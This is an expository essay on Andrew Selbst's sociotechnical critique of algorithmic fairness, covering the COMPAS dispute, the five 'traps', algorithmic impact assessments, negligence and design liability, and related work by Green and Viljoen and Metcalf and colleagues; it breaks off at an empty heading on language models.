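# Andrew Selbst's sociotechnical approach to AI governance and its spread

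## Why Selbst and his co-authors say software alone cannot be fair

Andrew Selbst is a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who studies how the law should deal with artificial intelligence. He argues, usually with computer scientists and social scientists, that nobody can judge an AI system by examining its software alone. For example, the effects of a model that scores criminal defendants depend on the judge who reads the score, the court that bought the model and the local rules about bail. Selbst and his co-authors call this combination a sociotechnical system, meaning technical parts, people, organizations and rules that produce an outcome together. They borrow the term from science and technology studies (STS), the field that examines how technology and society shape each other. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues,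 2019) presents the argument most fully, with fairness as the test case.

Selbst came to law from engineering. According to his CV, he earned bachelor's degrees in physics and electrical engineering and a master's in electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and designed circuits for two chip companies between 2005 and 2008. He graduated from the University of Michigan Law School in 2011, was a postdoctoral scholar at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, from 2017 to 2019, and joined UCLA in 2020.

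Selbst's early and widely read article on the subject, written with Solon Barocas, concerns hiring. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst 2014), which the California Law Review published in 2016, explained how a model can discriminate without anyone intending it, because the data it learns from reflect the prejudices of earlier decision-makers. Barocas and Selbst thought that American employment discrimination law would tolerate much of this, since an employer can defend a practice that predicts job performance, and the purpose of data mining is to find such predictors. They also doubted that engineers could fix the problem by themselves, because there is often no obvious way to correct data produced by past discrimination.

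### The dispute over COMPAS

Computer scientists approached discrimination through abstraction, a basic method of their field that describes a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. A programmer can use a sorting routine without knowing how it works inside or where the list came from. Researchers in fair machine learning treat fairness the same way. They define it mathematically, as some relation among a model's predictions, the true outcomes and the groups people belong to, and then build models to satisfy the definition.

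Several such definitions exist, and a public dispute over a product called COMPAS showed that they conflict. COMPAS, sold by Northpointe, is a risk assessment tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on the chance that they will commit another crime. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and compared them with new arrests over the following two years. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

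Northpointe argued that a medium or high score predicted about equally well for both groups. ProPublica's own figures support this. Among defendants with such scores, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants were arrested again. ProPublica had compared error rates across groups, while Northpointe compared predictive accuracy, and both had their numbers right.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two measurements pull apart. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends (the base rate), PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags. These quantities obey an identity:

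$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

In the Broward data, the base rate of reoffending was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of flagged people reoffend in each group and that the score misses 40% of reoffenders in each group. The identity then gives a false positive rate of about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants, not far from what ProPublica found. A designer can close that gap only by letting one of the other two rates differ between the groups.

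The conflict extends beyond COMPAS. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) starts from three conditions: a score should mean the same probability of reoffending in each group, people who will reoffend should get the same average score in each group, and so should people who will not. The paper proves that all three can hold together only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the prediction is perfect. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including a panel of human experts. Neither Kleinberg and his co-authors nor Chouldechova, who proved a similar result, claimed that mathematics could settle which condition to drop. Kleinberg and his co-authors declined to recommend one, and Chouldechova wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

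Both sides compared scores with later arrests, and neither measured what judges did with the scores. Chouldechova partly addressed this by modeling a hypothetical judge who always follows the score, giving the maximum penalty to everyone above the cutoff and the minimum to everyone else. The difference in average penalty between two groups of non-reoffenders is then the range of penalties times the difference in false positive rates. If penalties ranged from zero to ten months (again an invented range), ProPublica's rates would give black non-reoffenders an average of 4.5 months and white non-reoffenders 2.3.

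### Fairness as a property of the court

Selbst wrote the 2019 paper with danah boyd of Microsoft Research and Data & Society, the computer scientists Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, and the sociologist Janet Vertesi. Their core claim is that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that a technical tool is only part of such a system. They argue that calling the tool fair on its own is therefore a category error, because a tool is not the kind of thing that can be fair.

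Selbst and colleagues name several people who had already made similar criticisms of an earlier generation of AI. One was Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) studied people using a large photocopier with a computerised "expert" help system. Its designers had assumed that users act on plans, which a machine could recognise and respond to. Suchman argued that people improvise, using whatever the situation offers, and that plans are too vague to determine what they do. The designers could build the system because it did not respond to particular circumstances, but this also limited what it could do. Phil Agre, another early critic, trained in AI at MIT before he became a social scientist, and tried to persuade AI researchers to examine the assumptions behind their methods.

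The 2019 paper adds an account of where ordinary machine learning practice leaves out the social setting. It distinguishes three frames, or ways to draw the boundary of the system under study. In the algorithmic frame, the designer takes the data and labels as given and asks how accurately the model connects them. For a pretrial tool, this means asking how well it predicts missed court dates from case records. Questions of fairness cannot arise in this frame, because the only goal is to fit the labels.

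Most fair machine learning work uses the wider data frame, in which researchers examine the inputs and outputs themselves. They can ask whether arrest records overstate offending in one group, and can alter the training data or add a fairness constraint. The sociotechnical frame also includes the people and institutions that act on the output. A pretrial tool produces a score, but Selbst and colleagues hold that fairness should be measured by whether defendants are released without bail, released on bail or detained at arraignment.

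### Five traps, and what STS offers against them

The paper describes five "traps", or ways of leaving out the social setting. One is the framing trap, the failure to model the whole system in which a social goal such as fairness is supposed to hold. The invented numbers below illustrate its effect.

A tool assesses two groups, each containing 100 defendants who would return to court if released. It wrongly flags 10 of them in each group as high-risk. The judge detains everyone the tool flags, as well as 5 of the 90 it cleared in group A and 18 of the 90 it cleared in group B.

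| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Wrongly flagged, and detained | 10 | 10 |
| Cleared, but detained anyway | 5 | 18 |
| Tool's error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrongful detention | 15% | 28% |

The tool passes a test of equal error rates, and the court still jails low-risk people in group B at nearly twice the rate. No audit of the software would find the difference, because it arises after the software produces its scores. A judge's departures from the scores could also cancel out a bias in the tool. The tool's own errors still matter, since they account for 10 of the wrongful detentions in each group. But a guarantee about scores does not carry over to detentions unless somebody knows how judges respond. Selbst and his colleagues could already cite field research in which judges followed the scores inconsistently.

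Their remedy is what the sociologist John Law called heterogeneous engineering, which means considering the human and technical parts together during design. A mobile phone depends on chargers, network operators, standards bodies and regulators to make a call, so a handset designed without regard to them would be useless. Nobody can engineer a judge's decisions in the same way, and the authors do not suggest it. In the invented court, the remedy would mean recording how often the judge departs from the score in each group, and making any fairness claim about detentions instead of flags.

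Programmers learn early to value code that works anywhere. Machine learning encourages this habit because it groups problems by the type of prediction. Sorting defendants by whether they are likely to return to court is formally the same task as sorting borrowers by whether they are likely to repay, so the same method seems to work for both. The portability trap is the failure to understand that a tool designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. Even two courts can differ enough in what people there consider fair that a tool suited to one does not suit the other. Technical methods exist for adapting a model to new data, but Selbst and his colleagues object that these methods treat a change of context purely as a change in statistical distributions. They accept that avoiding the trap limits reuse, because a tool that models the judges of one county well is hard to move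 to the next.

Selbst and his co-authors draw on the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators developed by engineers in France that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator, or how they metered and paid for power. Akrich used the word "script" for a designer's built-in assumptions about how people will use a thing. By this reasoning, developers of a pretrial tool should write down its script: which court, decision and kind of user it is meant for, and what it is not for. Selbst and his co-authors worry especially about code labeled "fair", since the label can lead people elsewhere to adopt it without checking whether the script still fits.

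The COMPAS dispute is the paper's example of the formalism trap, the failure to account for the full meaning of social concepts such as fairness, which formulas cannot settle. Part of the difficulty is that definitions of fairness conflict, as Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues proved, and the choice among them has to depend on the setting. An employer whose résumé screen wrongly passes a candidate wastes an interview, while a pretrial tool that wrongly flags a defendant can put a person in jail. A court therefore has a reason to care about equal false positive rates that does not apply to an employer.

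Selbst and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that perhaps no formula is a valid definition of fairness. Fairness is partly procedural, since firing someone because of race is illegal but firing the same person for another reason is not, even though the outcome is identical. It depends on context, because a society's history and culture determine which distinctions between people are wrongful. It is also contestable. Legislation, lawsuits and campaigns keep changing what people accept as fair, so fixing one definition in code takes a side in an ongoing dispute. Their best example is a rule from American employment law that treats a group's selection rate as a sign of discrimination if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Computer scientists had turned this rule into a formal measure of bias. In court, however, a rate below 80% is only the first step in a case. The employer may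 reply that the test is job-related and a business necessity, and the worker may then reply that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

Selbst and his co-authors propose an alternative to formalism called the social construction of technology, a research programme of the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker. Pinch and Bijker held that different groups at first see different problems for a new technology to solve, and that its design settles once the groups that matter regard the problem as solved. They called this settling "closure", and it can come about by redefining the problem to fit the existing solution. Selbst and his co-authors fear that this will happen to fairness. Vendors and researchers have a say in which definition is adopted, while defendants have very little, so a formula that suits the vendors and researchers may become the accepted meaning of the word.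 Selbst and his co-authors would still have designers use mathematics, but ask them to consult the people a tool will affect, keep its value judgments visible, and give defence lawyers a formal way to contest a score before the judge.

Even a well-chosen definition of fairness can fail once a court starts using the tool, because the tool can change the court. Failing to understand how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the system that adopts it is called the ripple effect trap. Before risk scores, a probation officer made a recommendation and the judge formed a view of the defendant. A judge who is also given a score may defer to it because it looks rigorous or resist it as a private company's intrusion, and that response may change over time. The court's aims can shift as well. At sentencing, a dangerousness score is relevant to incapacitation, one of at least seven traditional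 reasons for punishment, and judges may come to give incapacitation more weight because it is the only one with a score.

STS research cannot predict such changes in detail, but it has documented patterns that designers can watch for. One is reinforcement politics, the computer scientist Rob Kling's term for the way existing groups use a new technology to defend or extend their power. The sociologist Stephen Barley found it in two hospitals that had acquired CT scanners, where radiologists and technicians fought over who could run the machine and interpret its images. Another pattern is reactivity, which means people changing their behaviour because they are being measured. COMPAS relied partly on a questionnaire that included a question about how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested. Defendants who guess the question's purpose have a reason to lie, and a model that assumes honest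 answers will then give the wrong scores. This part of the argument rests on an analogy with hospitals and a plausible conjecture about defendants. Selbst and colleagues therefore recommend pilot studies to find out what judges will do.

The last trap is solutionism, the failure to recognise that the best solution may not involve technology. Designers who start with a model and gradually add more of the court to it may end up with a good approximation, but they never ask whether to build the model. Selbst and his co-authors think it may be better not to build one when the meaning of fairness is politically disputed, or when the setting is too complex to model with the information available. Both problems arise to some degree in pretrial release. For example, "failure to appear" may in practice measure poverty, but finding out requires knowledge of defendants' lives in a given county, which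 the data may not show. The remedy, drawn from STS and the study of human-computer interaction, is to justify the decision to build before going ahead, and to be willing to shelve the project.

### The checklist and the concessions

Because that question can end a project, it makes sense to ask it first. The paper closes with a checklist that takes the traps in reverse order. Before building a fair machine learning tool, designers should determine whether it:

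1. is appropriate to the situation in the first place, given the social context and its politics (solutionism);
2. affects that context predictably enough that the problem it solves will still be the same problem afterwards (ripple effect);
3. can handle a full understanding of fairness, including procedure, context and dispute (formalism);
4. models the requirements of the actual place where people will use it (portability);
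5. includes the data and the people that bear on the local question of fairness (framing).

For pretrial release, the first item means asking whether a risk score suits the goal of reducing detention. Selbst and colleagues want designers to compare the score with the existing human process and with policies that would make it unnecessary, such as a presumption of release for people charged with nonviolent offences. If a legislature has already required a risk assessment, as Pennsylvania did for sentencing, the designer moves on to the remaining items. They also want anyone who builds a tool to publish the answers as limitations of the work.

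Selbst and his co-authors concede that abstraction is essential to computer science and that most individual papers in fair machine learning are excellent on their own terms. They agree that designers cannot plan for every social contingency, and that a boundary drawn around everything would lose the benefits of abstraction. In practice, they ask only that designers include at least one social element in the frame, such as how judges respond to scores, along with the technical ones, and say which parts of the system a fairness claim covers. Researchers without access to a court can still state the limits of their results.

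These concessions are hard to reconcile with the phrase "category error". If modelling the judge can produce a meaningful guarantee, then the framing trap is a case of incomplete modelling, and better data about judges would do much to repair it. The argument about formalism is different, because on that view no formula captures fairness, however much of the court it covers. Selbst and colleagues hold both positions, and partly resolve the conflict by treating a model as an approximation. It can support useful claims once it includes enough of its surroundings, but it fails where the meaning of fairness is disputed or the setting is too complex. They offer no test for how much is enough, and they ran no experiment, so field research is needed to find out how much a single social element would improve a fairness claim in a real court.

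## What Selbst draws from the argument for impact assessments, courts and negligence

Designers don't have to follow a checklist, so in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Selbst considers what would happen if a law made companies answer such questions. An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented study of the social harm a system is likely to do, which its developer or user usually completes before deployment. Selbst had already argued in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017) that police departments should have to write impact statements before adopting software that predicts crime. The idea of impact statements comes from the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before going ahead. The 2021 article is about private companies, whose own staff would largely decide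 what such a law meant in practice.

Selbst gives impact assessments two goals. They should make developers think about harm early, while a design is still easy to change, and they should leave a record of what the developers decided and why. That record can help courts assign blame and help legislators write better rules later.

Records of design decisions matter in a lawsuit over a discriminatory hiring model, which may depend on whether a less discriminatory model was available. To find out, a court would need to know why the developer chose to predict sales figures instead of, say, length of service, whether anyone tested other training data, and what the alternatives would have cost. In Selbst's view, the law gave companies no incentive to run those tests or record the answers.

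A regulator cannot get this information from a simple form. Selbst gives the example of Canada, where the government requires assessments of its own automated decisions. Its questionnaire relied on yes-or-no questions and drop-down menus to find out, for example, whether a system uses personal information and who collected the training data. Someone who learns that a hiring model uses personal data from a single source still does not know whether this made the model more biased, or whether another source existed. Selbst would ask the developer to describe every source, explain the choice and predict its effects.

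Open questions can also bring up harms the regulator never thought of. Selbst cites a satire in which Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin apply standard audit criteria to an imaginary algorithm that picks which elderly people to grind into a nutrient slurry, and certify it as fair, accountable and transparent. An auditor who asks only whether the selection is biased will miss the objection to killing people at all.

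The drawback of open questions is that they give the company discretion. Its engineers know how the system works and which alternatives they rejected, but the regulator usually does not, so the company decides how thoroughly to investigate and how much to write down.

### How a duty becomes paperwork

Selbst expects many companies to use that discretion in ways that defeat the law, often without meaning to. He attributes this to legal managerialism, in which an organization's priorities reshape the legal duties it carries out. He relies mainly on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law.

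Suppose a statute tells companies to "assess and reduce unfair outcomes". The phrase is vague, so each company's lawyers and compliance staff have to decide what it means. Because their employer cares about profit and efficiency, they describe the duty to their managers as a risk of lawsuits or bad publicity. The company then creates something visible, such as an ethics officer, a training course or a checklist, which may or may not reduce unfair outcomes. Eventually judges accept these measures as evidence that the company has complied, and by then the statute means roughly what the companies took it to mean.

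Edelman found that employers came to talk more about diversity than about discrimination, because managers could more easily give business reasons for diversity. The two subjects overlap, but a company can run a diversity programme without checking whether its promotion decisions are discriminatory. Selbst also cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that companies took data security more seriously than consumer privacy because the effect on profits was clearer. Research on "AI ethics" teams, which no law required, found that staff were under pressure to adopt only practices that did not hurt profits.

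Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, however, studied corporate privacy officers and argued that companies took privacy more seriously once managers treated it as an ordinary business risk. Managerialism can therefore help a law when its aims match the company's interests. It does the most damage when the two conflict, as with a profitable hiring model that discriminates.

Since the process starts with vague language, Selbst wants legislators to set some minimum outcomes in concrete terms and leave companies discretion beyond those minimums. He also wants the law to specify which harms count, drawing on Metcalf and colleagues (2021), who warned that the "impacts" in an assessment are stand-ins for the harms people suffer and can diverge from them. For example, an assessment might measure a gap in error rates when the harm is that people did not get jobs.

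The environmental law shows the risk of setting vague goals. Congress gave it ambitious aims, but the Supreme Court came to read it as purely procedural, so an agency may cause environmental damage as long as it has studied that damage properly. Selbst thinks a concrete minimum would be harder for courts to weaken through interpretation. He admits that this approach has a drawback, because companies given a list of requirements tend to do only what it says and treat the regulator as an opponent.

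### Why the record might survive

The first goal, getting companies to think about harm early, depends on each company's sincerity. A developer that sees the assessment as paperwork will not redesign a product because of it. Selbst therefore expects only organizations "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance" to meet this goal.

The second goal can be met even if some companies don't cooperate. If 100 companies build hiring models and 30 of them describe their choices honestly, a regulator could learn much of what it needs from those 30, because companies with similar products run into similar problems. Selbst also hopes that good practice will spread. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations in the same field become similar, partly because they copy one another and hire people with the same training. If leading companies take assessments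 seriously, others may follow. Selbst concedes that this hope may be unwarranted, and companies can copy methods of evasion just as easily.

Selbst's argument about partial compliance has a gap, because the 30 honest companies may not resemble the other 70. If the silent companies build the worst models, a regulator will learn a lot from the record about the problems of careful developers and little about those of the others. Managerialism can also affect the record, since lawyers who fear a lawsuit have a reason to keep the answers vague.

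Selbst recognises this second problem, which is one reason he does not insist on publication. European data protection law lets companies carry out assessments without publishing them, and he suggests that regulators could publish summaries of what they learn. Companies would probably speak more freely then, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the regulator had grown too close to the industry.

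The people a system affects would have little power in any of this. Selbst observes that many proposals call for community input but none explains in workable detail how to get it. A public comment period gives people one chance to respond, and local groups often lack the technical and legal expertise to use it. The European approach leaves consultation to the company, which may not know whom its product will harm. Someone also has to pay for people's time and decide who speaks for them. Selbst wants affected communities to have a say and eventually some control, but he offers no mechanism. Practitioners are still working on the problem. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, discuss a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José and ask how organizations respond once an assessment has produced evidence.

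Selbst raises two objections to the whole approach of using impact assessments. The first is political. Reformers "may get only one bite at the apple", so a weak law could use up the chance to pass a strong one. The second is that some uses, such as facial recognition, may need stricter rules immediately. He replies that legislators who do not know how these systems cause harm would be working "partly in the dark", and would probably meet more resistance from industry. He calls assessments an "achievable second-best approach" and accepts that stronger regulation may turn out to be right. His reply works better for hiring models, where the important choices are hidden, than for facial recognition, because people can object to being identified in the street without seeing the developer's notes.

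### What courts accept without noticing

Courts have to decide cases about AI whether or not legislators have acted. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024) argue in *Deconstructing Design Decisions* that judges who do not examine a technology's design end up adopting its designers' assumptions about who is responsible for what. They trace these assumptions to abstraction, which requires a designer to decide what counts as an input and as an output.

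Selbst and his co-authors use a coffee machine as an example. A bad grind is the manufacturer's fault if the machine grinds whole beans, but the user's problem if it takes ground coffee. If the instructions call for filtered water, a user who pours in bad tap water has no grounds for complaint. Each choice about inputs therefore implies a division of responsibility. It also implies that the user should not need to know what happens inside the machine. Engineers usually make these choices to save money or to make a component reusable, and seldom with liability in mind. After a while people forget that anyone made a choice. They call this forgetting "blackboxing", a term from the STS scholar Bruno Latour.

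They think this happened in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of COMPAS in sentencing. By their account, the court acknowledged that the tool could make errors but showed no interest in its training data or other design choices. It ruled that sentencing judges could use the score as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Selbst and his co-authors call this rule hollow because a judge who does not know when the score is likely to be wrong has little idea how far to discount it. The court also saw no unfairness in the vendor's secrecy, reasoning that it had not seen the design either.

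To show what judges could do instead, they work through a hypothetical negligence case in which a doctor uses image-recognition software to help diagnose cancer. The software classifies a malignant tumour as probably harmless, the doctor acts on that result, and the patient dies. The patient's estate sues the doctor, and the court has to decide whether it was reasonable to rely on the software.

In the first version, the hospital has told the doctor only that the software is more accurate than doctors on average. She has no basis for overruling it unless the mistake is visible to the naked eye. A court that blamed her would in effect treat any use of the software as negligent.

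In the second version, the cause of the error is known. The developers trained and tested the software on evenly lit images, and this image came from a room with a bright light in it. What the doctor should have done now depends on how the developers defined the input:

| Defined input | What the doctor can infer | Whose job the lighting appears to be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Evenly lit images" | Other images may give wrong results | The doctor's or hospital's |
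| "Images" | The software can cope with any lighting | The developer's |

The software, the image and the death are the same in both rows. Who is responsible depends on a few words in the specification, which the developers may have left out to help sales or by mistake.

Selbst and his co-authors want the court to treat the specification as a claim it can reject. Expert witnesses could help it consider whether the hospital should have tested the software on its own images, and who could have prevented the error more cheaply. If better lighting would cost the hospital little but preparing the software for every kind of light would cost the developer a lot, there is a case for making the hospital responsible, even though the specification said only "images". The court might also decide that errors in such software are common enough for a doctor to expect some, even if nobody could have predicted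 this one. It might still clear the doctor, and Selbst and his co-authors do not claim that examining the design will always change the result.

They apply the same reasoning to discrimination. An employer who bought a hiring model off the shelf may present it as something nobody can change. If the court agrees, the worker can't propose a modified version of the model, which is the most obvious way to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed. Yet developers can often train several equally accurate models, and can sometimes make a model less discriminatory without making it less accurate.

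### Whether judges are up to it

Selbst and his co-authors argue that judges cannot avoid second-guessing engineers, because technology now comes up in every kind of case. To those who doubt that judges can do this, since few have technical training, they reply that judges already do it when the law clearly tells them to.

Product liability is the clearest example. In many American states, a plaintiff who claims that a product's design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. *Rider v. Township of Freehold*, a New Jersey case, arose from a fatal crash in which a utility pole broke into the passenger compartment of a BMW. Experts described the car's thin sheet-metal floor and a gap between its front and rear subframes, and proposed designs that would have kept the pole out. The jury awarded just under $7 million.

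Copyright cases involve software more directly. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a federal appeals court set out a test for deciding whether one program copies another without repeating its exact code. The judge breaks the program down into its parts, removes whatever the programmer wrote for efficiency or compatibility or took from the public domain, and compares only the creative expression that remains. To do this properly, the judge has to retrace the programmer's choices and ask what else would have worked.

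The litigation over Aereo gives more mixed support. Aereo sent broadcast television over the internet through thousands of tiny antennas, each assigned to one viewer. If the relevant system was the whole array, Aereo was retransmitting programmes to the public like a cable company and needed a licence, whereas each transmission was private if the relevant system was a single antenna. Lower courts examined the design of Aereo and similar services and reached different conclusions. The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo in 2014, and its majority dismissed the technical differences from cable as irrelevant. Selbst and colleagues regard this dismissal as a failure of method, since one district court had ruled against a similar service after looking closely at how it worked.

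These cases are good evidence that judges can examine a design when the legal question requires it, but weaker evidence that they do it well, a question the authors set aside. Television networks and software companies can afford expert witnesses, which many criminal defendants cannot, and in *Loomis* the design was secret. Documents from an impact assessment would help. But the questions in the tumour case are not very technical. A court can find out how the training images were lit and what the hospital told the doctor without an explanation of how the model reaches its conclusions.

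### When the user could not have known

Some errors have no such simple explanation. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, examines how negligence law applies when a person relies on a decision aid, software that makes a recommendation but leaves the decision to its user. Negligence law holds people liable for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care and more care could have prevented it. But hospitals and banks buy decision aids because these tools can find patterns that people cannot see. When a tool recommends something surprising, its user often cannot tell whether it has found such a pattern or made a mistake.

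Suppose doctors at a hospital miss ten cancers a year, four of them through carelessness. The hospital then buys a diagnostic tool, and the number falls to five, all caused by errors that no doctor could have spotted. Fewer patients suffer, but the number who could win a negligence claim against a doctor drops from four to zero. The figures are invented, but this is the outcome Selbst fears. It is a good result if negligence law exists to prevent accidents, but Selbst is more concerned with compensation, and the five remaining patients have no claim against a doctor.

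He names four problems that AI creates for negligence law:

1. Users cannot predict the tool's errors or allow for them.
2. People have physical and mental limits when they work with machines. The driver of a partly automated car, for example, may not be able to take over in time.
3. AI brings its own security weaknesses into decisions that previously involved no software.
4. A tool's errors may fall more heavily on some groups than others, and a law built around individual fault has no good way to deal with a statistical pattern.

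An injured patient might sue the manufacturer under product liability law instead. Selbst does not want that to replace the user's duty, because professionals could then escape responsibility "by buying a fancier computer". Courts normally adapt to a new technology as people learn how to use it carefully. He doubts that this will happen quickly enough with AI, since companies keep their designs secret, the tools change fast, and experience in one setting may not apply in another. He thinks legislation should at least require tools to be transparent and interpretable, meaning that people can understand how the tools reach their results.

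The 2020 article attributes these difficulties largely to AI's "unique nature", while the 2024 article puts more weight on choices developers could have made differently. The two views are partly compatible. Someone who knew about the training images could have foreseen the lighting error, but perhaps nobody could foresee an error caused by a misleading pattern deep in the model.

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, takes the 2024 argument further. Abungu denies that AI is inherently opaque and unpredictable, and blames "abstraction choices" by developers who put accuracy and efficiency ahead of interpretability. In one example, an AI agent that schedules hospital operations wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer will say nobody could have foreseen this particular chain of events. Abungu replies that developers should not benefit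 from unpredictability they engineered. Abungu therefore argues that courts should treat physical injury from an agent's malfunction, misalignment or misuse as a foreseeable kind of harm when deciding whether the developer owed the patient a duty of care. The patient's family would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness led to the death.

Selbst and his co-authors asked courts in 2024 to examine design choices, and Abungu extends this by proposing a rule based on those choices. The proposal is harder to reconcile with the 2020 article, which treats the unpredictability of AI as a problem that negligence law may be unable to solve. Abungu's premise also needs more support than the 2024 article gives it. Opacity was a choice only if a more interpretable system could have scheduled the operations equally well; otherwise, the developer's only real choice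 was whether to release the agent. The proposal covers developers of agents that act with little or no human oversight, so it would not help a patient who sues a doctor for trusting a diagnostic tool.

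## How the argument spread through research and policy

Abungu openly builds on the work of Selbst and his co-authors. Their influence on most other research and policy is harder to establish. A citation shows that a document's authors knew of the work, but it may support only a passing sentence. A shared author or employer makes influence likely but does not show who influenced whom. Use of the word "sociotechnical" alone is weak evidence, since the word is decades older than the 2019 paper.

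Chen and Metcalf's May 2024 Data & Society brief, *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, traces the word "sociotechnical" to the Tavistock Institute, which a group of British sociologists founded after working for the military in the Second World War. One early client owned a coal mine where discontent and slowdowns were cancelling the expected gains in output per worker from new machinery. The miners had worked in small, stable teams that competed with one another and were paid by the weight of coal they dug. The new machines needed many workers at once, and output was measured collectively, so the teams and their rivalry disappeared. The researchers concluded that the owner had to treat the machinery and the miners' social life as a single "socio-technical system".

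Management theorists took up the term before STS scholars did, so an official who writes "socio-technical" may never have read Selbst or any STS. Chen and Metcalf add that the hyphen is more common in the management tradition.

### Algorithmic realism

Green and Viljoen (2020) draw on the 2019 paper in *Algorithmic Realism*, which they presented at the same conference a year later. They quote Selbst and colleagues on how fair machine learning turns vague ideas of fairness into mathematics, and also cite them for the point that researchers prize definitions that work in any setting. They then extend the criticism from fairness to computer science as a whole.

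Green and Viljoen criticize a way of thinking they call algorithmic formalism. Computer scientists who think this way regard themselves as neutral, so a developer of predictive policing software, for example, takes the existing definition of crime as given. These computer scientists judge an algorithm by properties that mathematics can express, such as accuracy and running time, and assume that algorithms suit every problem. Green and Viljoen report that students in data science ethics classes who questioned whether algorithms should address a social problem at all were told that the question was out of scope.

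For about a century, traffic planners have used mathematically sound models that assume extra road capacity reduces traffic. Drivers respond to a faster road by driving more, and congestion returns. The models leave out this response, so they greatly overstate the benefit. This is the ripple effect trap, and people's response is easier to observe on roads than in a courtroom.

Green and Viljoen doubt that adding more of society to a model, which they call "formalist incorporation", can solve the problem. In one of their examples, families had blocked the use of an algorithm, and its designers replied that they could model the families' concerns as further objectives. The criticism also applies to the 2019 paper, which asks designers to include at least one social element in the frame. A designer could comply by adding a variable for how often judges depart from the model's score. Selbst and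 colleagues would count that as progress, but Green and Viljoen would say it doesn't change how the designer thinks.

Green and Viljoen look to the history of American law for an alternative. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. Critics known as legal realists objected that the judges had reasoned from a general principle and ignored actual working conditions. They wanted courts to judge laws partly by their effects, and by the 1950s law students were learning to argue in those terms. Green and Viljoen want a similar change in the training of computer scientists, who would still use formal methods but would also ask whose interests a project serves, how people will respond to it and whether it needs an algorithm.

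One of the two authors had tried this while working for a city's emergency medical service, which wanted its ambulances to respond faster. The obvious project was an algorithm for dispatching ambulances. Studying the service showed that many ambulances were going to people struggling with homelessness, mental illness or addiction, who needed social services more than acute care. The author helped the service set up a unit that reached these people by bicycle or car and connected them with those services. The author also used the emergency data to decide where and when the unit should operate.

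The case illustrates the solutionism trap well, but the account comes from the person who did the work, and the paper gives no figures for response times before and after. The analogy with law also has limits, some of which Green and Viljoen acknowledge. Formalism has regained influence in American law in recent decades, and better-trained computer scientists could do little about a discriminatory policy or an exploitative business model.

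### Impacts as something institutions make

Research on impact assessments has closer personal ties to Selbst. Metcalf and colleagues wrote *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* largely at Data & Society, Selbst's former institute. One of them, Madeleine Clare Elish, had written with him about a proposed federal law on algorithms. The same five authors also published *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021), which cites Selbst's 2017 article on policing. Selbst in turn used their work in his 2021 article.

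The five authors compared impact assessments in human rights, data protection, privacy, public finance and the environment. They warned that impacts can differ from harms, a point Selbst took up. They based this warning on the view that an institution constructs an "impact" in order to evaluate a project. The harm is real, but an institution can act only on what its procedures can record, and its choice of what to measure also determines who has to measure it and who has to fix it.

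An accurate assessment can miss most of the harm a system causes. In a hypothetical example, a welfare agency uses software to detect fraud, and its assessment counts wrongly stopped payments and the days taken to restore them. If a family loses its home while waiting, the assessment records only one error, corrected in three weeks. Metcalf and colleagues recommend defining impacts as close to the actual harms as possible, with help from the people affected.

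Better measures would not be enough without somebody to act on them. Watkins and colleagues borrow a definition of accountability in which one party gives an account of a system to a forum that can judge it and propose changes. The definition also covers the relationship between the party and the forum, the criteria for judging and the consequences. A company that assesses its own product and files the result has given an account, but nobody has the power to demand a different design. Selbst assumes such a forum exists when he hopes that a regulator could learn from the record, while Watkins and colleagues treat creating one as the main task.

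### Language models

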